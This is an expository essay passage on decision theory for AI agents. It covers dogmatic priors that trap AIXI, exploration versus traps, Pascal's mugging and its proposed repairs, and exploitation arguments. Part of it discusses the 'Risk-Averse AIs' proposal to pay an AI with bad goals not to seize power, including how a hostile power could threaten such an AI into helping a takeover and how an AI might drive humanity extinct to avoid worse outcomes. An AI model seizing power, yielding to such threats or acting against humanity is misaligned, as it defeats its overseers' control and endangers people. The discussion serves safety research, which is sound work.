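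Corollary 8 extends this to the agent's actual performance. For any computable policy π and any margin, however small, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI's total reward fall within that margin of π's in every environment. The proof uses discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the total, so for a margin of 1% a designer only has to control those 44 steps. The agent can meet only finitely many histories during those steps, and π has a positive expected reward under ξ after each of them. The designer can therefore set the ε of the dogmatic prior below the smallest of these values, and AIXI will not deviate from π during the first 44 steps.

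Corollary 9 covers an agent with a finite lifetime, which gives no weight to rewards after some step m. For any policy, even an uncomputable one, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones throughout the agent's life. The policy need not be computable because a finite table can list everything it does in m steps.

Leike and Hutter apply their theorem to an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. Suppose the policy π gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow π, so it earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The threat of hell doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. Once that agent has learned that π is about to get a bit wrong, it has nothing to lose by predicting the other value.

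The problem also affects a well-known measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Under some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

### How much weight the fear needs

Suppose an agent has two levers and a discount factor of 0.9. It knows that lever A pays 0.1 at every step. Under the ordinary hypothesis, lever B pays 0.9 at every step. Under the penalty hypothesis, pressing B even once makes that reward and all later rewards 0. If p is the probability of the penalty hypothesis, the agent's choice comes down to two sums:

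Pressing A forever = 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1

Pressing B = (1 − p) × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9(1 − p)

The agent stays with A if 9(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, if p is above 8/9, or about 89%. The discount factor cancels out because it multiplies both steady streams of reward by the same amount. In general, if A gives a reward of a and B gives a reward of b, the agent stays with A whenever p is above 1 − a/b.

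| Lever A pays | Lever B pays under the ordinary hypothesis | Weight the penalty hypothesis needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 11.1% |
| 0.899 | 0.9 | 0.11% |

To keep the agent on a very poor policy, the penalty hypothesis must have a large probability. With a probability of 0.11%, it can only stop the agent from making an improvement of about the same size. In the mugging, a bigger threatened loss can make up for a smaller probability, but here the agent can lose at most its whole future reward, which is worth only 1 while it presses A.

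The failure occurs even though every reward lies between 0 and 1, so bounding utility does not prevent it. With ε at 0.09, the dogmatic prior gives the penalising environment a weight of about 92%, which is enough to keep the agent on lever A. If A's reward later dropped to 0.05, continuing with A would be worth 0.5 and trying B would be worth about 0.74, so the agent would try B, as the theorem's condition implies.

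### Why evidence never corrects the belief

Suppose the agent presses lever A a million times and gets 0.1 each time. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so the agent multiplies both weights by 1 and still gives the penalty hypothesis 92%. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that, in their construction, the weight of the penalising environment stays constant for as long as the agent follows π.

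Advice would not help either. The penalising environment copies the ordinary one until the first deviation, so a message on the agent's screen that lever B is safe would be equally likely in both, and the agent would learn nothing from it about what B does.

A single press of B would settle whether the penalty hypothesis is true, because a reward of 0.9 would reduce its probability to zero. But the agent has already taken this into account, since 9(1 − p) is the value of pressing B and then acting on the result. That value is still less than 1, so the agent is right, given its beliefs, not to press B.

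AIXI's other beliefs may be very accurate. While it follows its policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the truth. But it never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

A prior that treats two actions equally can still become lopsided. Suppose the agent gives 48% to the hypothesis that pressing A leads to hell, 48% to the hypothesis that pressing B does, and 4% to neither. An engineer then tests the machine by pressing A and gets a reward of 0.1. This rules out the first hypothesis and raises the probability of the second to 0.48/0.52, or about 92%, so the agent will now stay with A. Opposite penalty hypotheses may cancel out at the start, but experience rules out only those about actions that someone has tried.

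Theorem 7 shows that some universal priors are this bad, but it doesn't show that a sensible one would be, and one can object that nobody would choose the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They mention Müller's attempt to find one by considering how easily machines simulate each other, but he found that his method had no solution.

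Another idea is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, but this would exclude complicated dogmas more reliably than simple ones. Running the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 4 bits when ε is 0.09. In the other direction, the program must include descriptions of the standard machine, π and ε, and a policy like "always press lever A" has a very short description. The requirement also leaves open how to choose the standard machine.

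Later work treats the result as a limit on what universal priors can guarantee. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the known guarantees for universal prediction allow terrible decisions, because the number of errors on any given sequence is finite but can be arbitrarily large. It concludes that a class of machines with good properties for induction must not allow arbitrary weights on environments.

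The problem also remains when the agent understands that it is part of the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat those actions as evidence about which universe they are in. An ordinary agent may fear that pressing lever B will cause a disaster. An agent of this kind can also believe that pressing B would show it had been in a low-reward universe. Meulemans and colleagues think this could make the trap worse.

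One can prove that for any environment containing several agents, and any deterministic policies for those agents, each agent can have beliefs under which its policy is the best response. Nothing the agents observe ever contradicts these beliefs. The agents can therefore settle into any pattern of behaviour, however bad, with each convinced that changing course would be catastrophic.

### Making the agent explore

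The agent will not choose to test its belief, but a designer can force it to, most simply by making it act at random occasionally. With the two levers, this is enough because the agent will eventually press B. In more complicated environments, random actions can miss opportunities that come up only rarely. Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores more deliberately. It calculates how much it could expect to learn from a period of exploration and explores whenever this exceeds a threshold, which falls over time.

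In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the agent instead picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and acts for a while as if it were certain to be in that environment. Then it updates its weights and picks again. Each period has to be long enough to include most of the reward the agent cares about at that point.

In the lever example, each time the agent picks a hypothesis, it has about an 8% chance of picking the ordinary one, in which case it presses B. It takes about 12 picks on average to press B, and the chance that it still hasn't done so after 50 is just over 1%. If B turns out to be safe, the agent permanently drops the penalty hypothesis.

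Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* for any countable class of environments that includes the true one. The expected gap between the performance of an agent using Thompson sampling and the best possible performance from its current position shrinks to zero. This addresses the problem of the dogmatic prior, since it holds whatever positive weights the agent started with. But the proof gives no rate of convergence, and a bad prior can make convergence very slow. If the agent puts almost all its weight on a single mixture of environments, it will nearly always pick that mixture and act just as AIXI would.

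Exploration can also lose far more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with one arm that the agent knows to be nearly perfect and many others, of which one is perfect and the rest give nothing. If the good arm gives 0.999 per pull and there are 1,000 others, an agent that sticks to the good arm misses out on 1 unit of reward over 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the perfect one, and loses about 500 units.

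### When the traps are real

The losses on the slot machine are temporary. Pressing lever B is a good experiment if the penalty hypothesis is false, but if it is true, the agent ends up permanently in hell, where every policy earns 0. The proof about Thompson sampling does not count this as a failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation, and in hell no policy does better than any other.

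Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that such an agent has no incentive to avoid traps and has to explore all of them "because they might contain hidden treasure." They also prove a stronger result, that the agent's average loss per step compared with the best informed policy tends to zero, but only for environments in which it can recover from its mistakes. An agent that could rely on being able to recover would have much less reason to fear lever B.

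Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed how badly an agent can fare without that assumption. They consider an agent that is certain to eventually perform optimally, from wherever it is, in every computable environment. They also assume that the true environment offers no way of getting almost the highest reward forever. Then, with probability 1, every describable event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it became unable to seriously harm itself.

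The proof reverses the dogmatic prior by replacing the punishment with a reward. For any course of action that the agent has tried some number of times, there is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent tries it once more, then gives the highest reward forever. This environment fits everything the agent has seen, so an agent that must do well in every computable environment has to keep trying the course of action forever. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%.

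Cohen and colleagues argue that Thompson sampling and BayesExp both lead to this outcome. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out.

They conclude that AIXI may be reasonable when it stops exploring, and give an example that involves no hell. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should try it. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never give 1 is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent should then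 give up, so it will never find out if the action starts giving 1 at step 200.

An agent that stops exploring for this reason behaves just like one with a dogmatic prior, and neither will see anything that proves it wrong. They differ in whether the prior was reasonable, so a designer who forces both to explore will rescue the dogmatic agent but may destroy the reasonable one. Leike (2016) wrote in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that it is generally unclear how an agent should make this trade-off. Meulemans and colleagues still consider it a critical open challenge to find exploration that is both safe and strong enough to overcome dogmatic beliefs.

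The most developed compromise is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which maximises expected reward most of the time but sometimes hands control to a mentor, possibly a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to do this. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, provided it doesn't plan further and further ahead as time goes on. They also prove that it hands over control less and less often. If the mentor presses lever B and gets 0.9, that refutes the penalty hypothesis without the agent having to risk the penalty itself.

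Mentee's own choices can still be dangerous, since it may do something its mentor never did. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also switches to a mentor's policy at random intervals that grow longer over time, but it has an added rule meant to keep it from doing anything unprecedented.

Both designs depend on what the mentors know. A mentor who presses lever B when it is a trap will ruin the agent, just as random exploration would. If B is safe but no mentor has ever pressed it, Mentee can press A forever and still do as well as its mentor.

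## Repairs to the agent's beliefs and values

Exploration can correct an agent's mistake about a lever it can press. It can't test the stranger's claim in *Pascal's Mugging*, because no experiment would reveal who runs a computer outside our universe. For claims like this, researchers have proposed changing how the agent calculates. It could assign less probability to claims that its choice affects vast numbers of people, stop counting losses beyond some limit, or ignore very small probabilities. Any of these changes can keep the agent from giving in to the stranger, but each makes it choose badly in other situations.

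### Lowering the probability of vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's post that if the lives of 20 quadrillion people depend on what one person does with five dollars, nearly everyone involved is a victim and only one person holds the money. Before hearing any evidence, a person should therefore put the chance of being the one with the money at about 1 in 20 quadrillion. The resulting rule, called a leverage penalty, divides the prior probability of a hypothesis by the number of people whose fate the agent would control if the hypothesis were true.

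Let N be the number of victims, v the loss the agent attaches to each, and s the probability it would give the story without the penalty. If complying would remove the danger, then:

(p − q) × L = (s/N) × (N × v) = s × v

The number of victims cancels out. If v is 1,000 and complying loses the agent 10, it complies only if s is above 1%, however many victims the stranger names. De Blanc's theorem also does not apply under the penalty, because the theorem assumes a computable lower limit on the probabilities. Each hypothesis now adds at most s × v to the expected loss, and the total is finite because the values of s for rival hypotheses add up to no more than 1.

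*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the writer Gwern, points out that an agent with the penalty would start out thinking that humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming was one in billions or trillions, because stopping it would affect the billions or trillions of people who will live in the coming centuries. That seems far too pessimistic. The reasoning behind the penalty also applies only to beings who could have found themselves in the agent's place. A paperclip could never have been the one holding the five dollars, so an AI that values paperclips has no such reason to doubt a threat against 20 quadrillion of them.

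Yudkowsky's own objection, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), is that evidence could never convince an agent that starts with a probability as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. Suppose the stranger responds to the agent's doubts by tearing open the sky. Someone who would believe him after enough such marvels must have started with a higher probability. If the agent recorded a billion bits of marvels, they could favour the stranger's story over random noise in its sensors by a factor of at most 2 to the power of a billion, a number with about 300 million digits. The penalty is far larger, so the agent would go on blaming its sensors. It would reject good measurements of a new energy source for the same reason, if the discovery let it help enough people.

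The penalty distorts the agent's beliefs more than its choices. Take 20 quadrillion victims and an s of one in a million. The penalised probability is 5 × 10⁻²³, and evidence that favours the story by a factor of 100,000 raises it to 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Multiplying this by the number of victims and by 1,000 units per victim gives an expected loss of 100, so the agent hands over the money even though it is almost certain that the story is false. It will also get wrong any decision that depends on whether its sensors have failed.

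Gwern extends the idea from people to rewards of any kind by making the agent's prior probability of receiving a reward fall in proportion to the reward's size. If the agent gives a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance to a reward of 10 quadrillion, it gives a 1 in 100 quadrillion chance to a reward of 1,000 quadrillion, and the expected reward is 10 in both cases. A mugger who can't persuade the agent with a small promise therefore can't do so by promising more.

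The agent's trust could also fall faster than the promise grows, but Gwern argues that this makes the agent inconsistent. Instead of asking once for 20 dollars, a mugger could ask for a penny 2,000 times, promising a small reward each time. The agent might accept all the small deals and refuse the large one, although the totals are the same. A linear prior has the same problem, although Gwern claims that it avoids it. Suppose trust falls in proportion to the size of the promise, so that the agent expects five cents from any promise. It will pay a penny for five expected cents 2,000 times, but refuse to pay 20 dollars for five expected cents. Only an agent whose trust did not fall at all would treat the two offers alike, and the original mugger could exploit that agent.

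### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

A bound on utility leaves the agent's beliefs alone. If the agent can lose at most B units, then L in the compliance inequality can't exceed B, and the agent complies only if:

p − q > c/B

If the agent can lose at most 2,000,000 units of utility, and complying loses it 10, it complies only if refusing raises the probability of the maximum loss by more than 1 in 200,000. Below that threshold, it refuses however terrible the threat is. A commenter under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* described a bound on the agent's utility as a bound on what the mugger can offer.

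The designer still has to choose B. In the heron case, the difference in probability is 0.0001, so the agent refuses to print only if B is below 100,000. The householder who could spend 300 units to insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire does so only if B is above 300,000.

| Largest loss the agent can suffer | Expected loss avoided by printing "heron" (cost 10) | Expected loss avoided by insuring (cost 300) | What the agent does |
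|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 100 | 400 | Prints and insures |
| 200,000 | 20 | 200 | Prints and does not insure |
| 50,000 | 5 | 50 | Does neither |

No bound gets both cases right, and a bound of 200,000 gets both wrong. A gradual limit would do no better than a sudden one, because to get both right the agent would have to count the threatened loss of 1,000,000 as less than 100,000 and the smaller loss of 400,000 in a fire as more than 300,000.

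A bound on utility does even less against a credible threat of moderate size. The researcher with the computer virus demanded 100 million dollars to prevent a loss of 150 million, and a bound matters there only if it is so low that the agent barely cares about losing 150 million dollars. A bound also doesn't fix the dogmatic prior, because every reward in that case was already between 0 and 1.

Gwern describes what can go wrong when an agent reaches the limit on its utility. An immortal agent that could enjoy at most 20 billion units of pleasure might live for a million years, reach its limit, and then stop moving and starve, because nothing more it did would have any value to it. An agent built to reduce human suffering could reach its limit while the population and its suffering kept growing. Setting the limit high enough to avoid these problems makes the agent easier to mug.

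Some of this comes from cutting utility off sharply. Another commenter under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggested compressing an unbounded utility scale into a finite range while keeping every outcome in the same order. An agent built this way still prefers curing 1,000,001 people of cancer to curing 1,000,000 and receiving a dollar. It always values further improvements, though each one less than the last, and it differs from the original agent only when choosing between gambles.

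Those gambles can be unfair to the people the agent is supposed to help. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that an agent with bounded utility that judges outcomes by adding up well-being will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose the agent can either give 1,000 people 1 unit of well-being each for certain or toss a coin that gives each of them 3 units on heads and nothing on tails. Each person's expected well-being is 1 from the certain option and 1.5 from the coin. Let the agent's utility be 1 − e^(−total/500), which never exceeds 1. The certain option has an expected utility of 0.86 and the coin 0.50, so the agent picks the option that is worse in expectation for all 1,000 people. This counts against the agent only if expected well-being is the right measure of each person's interests under risk.

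### Capping gains but not losses

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to have a utility function that is bounded on one side only. The aim is to make it possible to pay an AI with bad goals not to seize power. Its main example is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars. As wealth grows, utility approaches but never exceeds 1, so owning the universe is worth barely more to the AI than owning 1,000 dollars. If the AI sees a 50% chance of taking over the world and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, a promise of about 394 dollars is enough to make it cooperate.

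The cap on gains works well against promises. This AI will give up 20 dollars only for a promise it thinks has at least an 18% chance of being kept, even if someone promises it the universe. Outsiders whom the AI trusts less than its developers can't outbid the developers by offering more.

The same formula has no lower limit for losses. Its value is about −22,000 when w is −1,000, and about −2.7 × 10⁴³ when w is −10,000. Money may have a floor at zero, but other things an AI might care about do not. In the online discussion of the proposal, Elliott Thornley, who helped write it, considered an AI for which w is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Suppose someone threatens to make 10,000 red paperclips unless this AI gives up 20 blue ones. Giving in lowers its utility by about 0.22. If giving in would remove the threat, the AI does so whenever the probability that the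 threat would be carried out is above about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁵. An AI whose utility was simply w would give in only if that probability were above 0.002.

*Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges some of this. If such an AI valued human welfare, it might refuse to do something almost certain to bring great benefits because it added a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. The paper proposes letting the AI spend its pay on making a catastrophe less bad, since the formula places a very high value on the first small improvement in a terrible outcome. An AI with a 90% chance of being able to do this would accept about a tenfold increase in the risk of catastrophe. It would need a 99.9% chance to accept a thousandfold increase. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore advises companies not to combine the formula with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

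Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, asked Thornley about a threat from a hostile power. The power would tell the AI to help it take over the world, or else it would launch red paperclips into space and destroy the Earth. Thornley replied that the AI would try to minimise the chance of a catastrophe that nothing had softened. This requires both that the power carries out its threat and that the AI's attempts at mitigation fail. The AI therefore gives in if:

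P(threat carried out if it refuses) / P(threat carried out if it gives in) > P(mitigation fails if it gives in) / P(mitigation fails if it refuses)

Suppose the probability that the power carries out its threat is 3 in a million if the AI refuses and 1 in a million if it gives in. The left side is then 3, and would still be 3 if the probabilities were 3 and 1 in a trillion. So the hostile power needs hardly any credibility, as long as its behaviour depends on whether the AI gives in. Thornley expects the right side to be larger, because developers can watch the AI closely and withdraw its pay if it misbehaves.

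Dai answered that nothing could make up for the launch and the destruction of the Earth, so mitigation would fail whatever the AI did and the right side would be about 1. Thornley suggested paying the AI extra for reporting threats. He added that developers could threaten to make a few red paperclips themselves if they caught the AI working for someone else, though he was unsure whether they would find this ethically acceptable. His reply makes the AI's conduct depend on who can arrange the more responsive incentives, and it does not rely on the cap on gains.

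Training may also not produce exactly the intended attitude. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites early experiments in which language models that had learned risk aversion on small gambles applied it substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the training had an unwanted side effect, a stronger preference for short-term reward. It advises against relying on such training for safety until researchers understand how the two are connected.

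### Ignoring small probabilities

The remaining repair is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 to solve a puzzle he had invented, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, then pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each value of n adds one dollar to the expected prize, and the total is infinite. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 2,000 counts only the first ten values of n and will pay at most 10 dollars to play. Bradley Monton defended the rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and called it Nicolausian discounting.

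With the same threshold of 0.0005, the agent in the heron case treats the probabilities 0.0003 and 0.0002 as zero and refuses to print. The householder's 0.001 chance of a fire is above the threshold, so the householder buys insurance. The threshold handles both cases correctly, which no bound on utility could do. It also protects the agent from the mugger without limiting what the agent can care about.

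The householder could also describe the danger as four separate risks. Suppose the wiring, the chimney, the stove and lightning each contribute 0.00025 to the chance of a fire. Each risk is below the threshold, so the householder ignores all four and doesn't insure. A commenter under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagined a diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time will ignore them all, although the chance of catching at least one is about 63%.

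An exploiter can use the same weakness in reverse. If a threat with a probability of 0.0003 is too unlikely to count, the exploiter can name ten different disasters, each with that probability, and warn that at least one will happen. If the disasters are independent, the probability of at least one is about 0.003, which is above the threshold. Tail Discounting, one version of the rule that Kosonen examines, avoids some of this problem. It orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end if their combined probability is small enough. Four kinds of fire that do the same damage then count together, however the householder describes them.

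In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala tried to find a principled threshold below which an agent could ignore a probability. He reasoned that expected utility is a good guide because wins and losses average out over many choices. Suppose an agent is offered a 10⁻²¹ chance of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. If it accepted one such deal every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion deals, the chance of none paying off would be 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore proposed ignoring a probability if the agent can expect the event to happen less than once in all the deals of that kind it will make in its lifetime.

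In his example, an agent has 1,000 units of time. Action A takes 1 unit, succeeds a third of the time and has an expected utility of 2. Action B takes 3 units, succeeds once in 100 trillion attempts and has an astronomically large expected utility. Action C takes 5 units, succeeds 1 time in 100 and has an expected utility of 20. Always choosing B would produce about 3 × 10⁻¹² successes on average, so the agent counts it as worthless. Always choosing A is worth 2,000 and always choosing C is worth 4,000, so the agent chooses C.

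Sotala admitted that requiring one expected occurrence is too strict, because people who followed the rule would not wear seat belts. The householder would not buy insurance either, since a 1 in 1,000 annual risk over 60 years adds up to only 0.06 expected fires. Sotala could lower the requirement, but he had no principle for choosing a new figure. A commenter noted that an agent with an 80-year life would ignore a disaster that happens every 80.01 years and devote itself to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. If the disaster is bad enough, smoothing the threshold only moves this jump to rarer events.

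A rule based on lifetimes also protects machines less than it protects people. An AI that makes a million decisions a second for ten years makes about 3 × 10¹⁴ decisions, so it may have to take seriously a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per decision. And someone who finds that the AI ignores a threat with a probability of 0.0001 can repeat the threat 10,000 times, raising the expected number of occurrences to one.

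### How an exploiter takes a discounter's money

Another commenter under Sotala's post proposed an inverse lottery. Ten thousand people take tickets and receive $1 each, except for one randomly chosen "winner", who must pay $20,000. Suppose a single agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold of 0.0005 is offered the tickets one at a time. Each ticket has a 0.0001 chance of being the bad one, so the agent accepts it. If the agent takes all 10,000 tickets, it collects $9,999 and pays $20,000, so it is certain to lose $10,001.

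An agent that considered its tickets together would refuse the fifth, when the combined risk reaches the threshold. Kosonen argues that a harder problem remains, which is that a discounter violates an axiom called Independence. Under Independence, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative to both is the same. A discounter can fail to do this because multiplying a risk by the chance of facing it can push the risk below the threshold.

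Suppose the householder is selling the house, and there is a 40% chance that the sale will fall through. If it does, the householder is under contract to pay 300 units for insurance. Without the contract, the chance of losing an uninsured house to fire is now 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.0004, which the householder treats as too small to count. The contract therefore looks like a waste, with an expected cost of 120 units. An exploiter offers to cancel it for 50, and the householder agrees.

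If the sale falls through, the chance of a fire is 0.001 again, and the householder takes it into account. Insurance is now worth 400 to the householder, who buys it from the exploiter for 350. The householder has then paid 400 in total, compared with 300 under the original contract. If the sale goes ahead, the householder has paid 50, compared with nothing under the original contract.

A householder who looks ahead will not pay to cancel a contract and then buy it back, but the exploiter can sell them something else. Suppose there is no contract, and the householder knows that after a failed sale they won't be able to resist buying insurance for 300. They now see that purchase as a mistake, so it is worth paying 50 to make it impossible. They could get the same result for free by not buying the insurance later.

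Kosonen examines several ways to avoid exploitation, including resolute choice, in which an agent commits to a plan at the start. The resolute householder leaves the house uninsured after the sale fails, so the exploiter earns nothing. This works only if the agent is willing to disregard the risk it actually faces. Early enough in an agent's life, the chance of ending up in any particular dangerous situation is tiny, so an agent that made all its plans then might ignore nearly every danger it later faces.

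### Why every rule has an unwelcome consequence

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features, so these difficulties are not due to poor choices of bound or threshold. Their argument starts with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

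Each exchange looks like an excellent deal, since the person gets ten times as much life for a 0.1% smaller chance. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10²². A theory that approves of every exchange, and of the whole series, is reckless because it recommends giving up something certain for a tiny chance of something enormous.

A theory can avoid this by ruling out one of the exchanges. This makes the theory timid, because at some point an agent that follows it will refuse any gain, however large, to avoid slightly reducing its chance of getting what it has. Bounded utility and discounting are both timid, though the refusals begin at very different points.

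| Rule | Last ticket accepted | Years of life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected years | None is the last | No limit | Approaches zero |
| Maximise the bounded utility 1 − e^(−years/100) | 3rd | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Maximise expected years, ignoring chances below 0.0005 | 7,597th | 10⁷'⁵⁹⁷ | 0.05% |

The discounter trades a certain year of life for a 1 in 2,000 chance of a longer life, and then refuses any further trades. The agent with bounded utility stops trading early, but it would turn down a lower chance of a million or a billion years to keep its 99.7% chance of 1,000 years.

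The remaining option is to approve each exchange but still rank the last ticket below the first. The theory is then non-transitive, meaning that it can rank B above A and C above B without ranking C above A. An agent that followed it would make all 50,000 exchanges, pay a fee to get its first ticket back, and then be willing to repeat the process.

The argument still applies to an agent with a leverage penalty, because the penalty changes only the probabilities the agent assigns, not how it values prospects given those probabilities. If the agent accepts the devil's probabilities, it must still be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

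Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, thinks recklessness is the least bad of these. Besides arguments like Beckstead and Thomas's, he uses one about ancient Egypt that goes back to Derek Parfit. If an agent's utility levels off as the world's total value rises, its choices today can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though it can't affect them.

Suppose an agent's utility is w/(w + 1,000), where w is the total value in the world's history, and it can either add 100 for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 2,000. If the past contributed nothing, the certain gain raises expected utility by 0.091 and the gamble by 0.067, so the agent takes the certain gain. If the past contributed 10,000, the certain gain raises it by 0.0008 and the gamble by 0.0014, so the agent takes the gamble. Its decision about whom to help could therefore depend on how good life was in ancient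 Egypt. Maximising expected total value avoids this because the past adds the same amount to both options.

*Risk-Averse AIs* shows how a bounded agent might also avoid the problem. The formula 1 − e^(−0.01w) gives the same choices whatever the background level of w. Only exponential formulas like this one and straight lines have this property, and none of them is bounded on both sides. A designer who wants the agent's choices not to depend on the background level must therefore leave the value of gains, losses or both without a limit.

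Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to make choices that they know they would reject if they learned more. These are serious problems even if fanaticism sounds absurd, since people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. Kosonen, however, points out that two principles behind such arguments conflict, so a defender of fanaticism can't keep both. One is that unaffected parts of the world should not matter. The other is stochastic dominance, which says that a prospect is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some.

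Kosonen also imagines a universe of reckless agents. Satan offers each planet a tiny chance of creating an immense number of happy worlds if its inhabitants agree to suffer for 50 years each time they lose. They can accept 20 million offers before their sun makes life impossible. Every planet accepts because the expected value is enormous, so the universe is almost certain to contain nothing but misery.

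How easily an agent can be exploited matters more to its designer than it does in the philosophical debate. Anyone who can describe a large enough reward or penalty can exploit a reckless agent, while a timid agent misses out only when someone really does offer it a small chance of something vast. This is a reason to prefer timidity in a machine that takes messages from strangers, though it doesn't show that timidity is correct.

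### Whether exploitation would force AI systems to maximise expected utility

The householder's losses suggest that a capable AI would not remain a discounter for long. The general argument uses a theorem that any agent satisfying four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. An agent satisfies completeness if it can compare any two prospects, and transitivity if its preferences never form a cycle. The other two axioms are independence, which the householder violated, and continuity, which infinite utilities violate. If violating an axiom exposes an agent to guaranteed losses, and if developers and competition remove such weaknesses, advanced AI systems should end up as expected utility maximisers.

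In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) argues that this fails at two points. Nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a certain loss. The closest result concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This is strange, but each penny buys the agent a reduction in risk. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering would behave this way.

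Bales doubts that even such an agent would be easy to exploit. If someone promised it infinite value for 100 pounds, the person might be lying, and the agent could probably find a better way to spend the money in pursuit of infinite value. It would then refuse the offer, but it still wouldn't be behaving sensibly, because it would spend the 100 pounds on some other remote chance of infinite value.

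His other objection is that avoiding all exploitation may not be worth the effort. Companies compete in harsh markets, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit this and voting has other advantages. The work needed to remove every such flaw from an AI could instead make it better at something else, and exact expected utility maximisation is too hard to compute for any detailed model of the world.

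Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation in the situations they are most likely to meet. The strength of this push will depend on who deals with the systems. He notes that an adversary might obtain an AI's source code, which would make it much easier to find trades like the ones that cost the householder money.

The push would not necessarily produce a reckless agent. Kosonen observes that the standard axioms imply a bounded utility function, so an AI that satisfied them completely would be timid. It would also remain vulnerable to most of the ways people exploit each other. As Bales points out, fraudsters succeed by giving false information and nations extract concessions by threatening force, and both methods work on a victim whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

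## Why threats call for precommitment

Better beliefs and consistent preferences don't protect a victim from a nation that threatens force. But the nation may be making the threat only because it expects the victim to give in, whereas a flood happens regardless of how the victim is expected to respond.

### The threat game

Suppose a blackmailer can demand 10 units from an agent and threaten to destroy something worth 100 units to the agent if it refuses. He would lose 5 units by destroying it. The blackmailer first decides whether to make the threat. If he does, the agent yields or refuses. If the agent refuses, the blackmailer decides whether to carry out the threat.

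We can predict the outcome by working backward from the last step. After a refusal, the blackmailer would lose 5 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so he won't do it. The agent can foresee this and refuse. A blackmailer who foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat. His threat is not credible, meaning that the agent has no good reason to expect him to carry it out.

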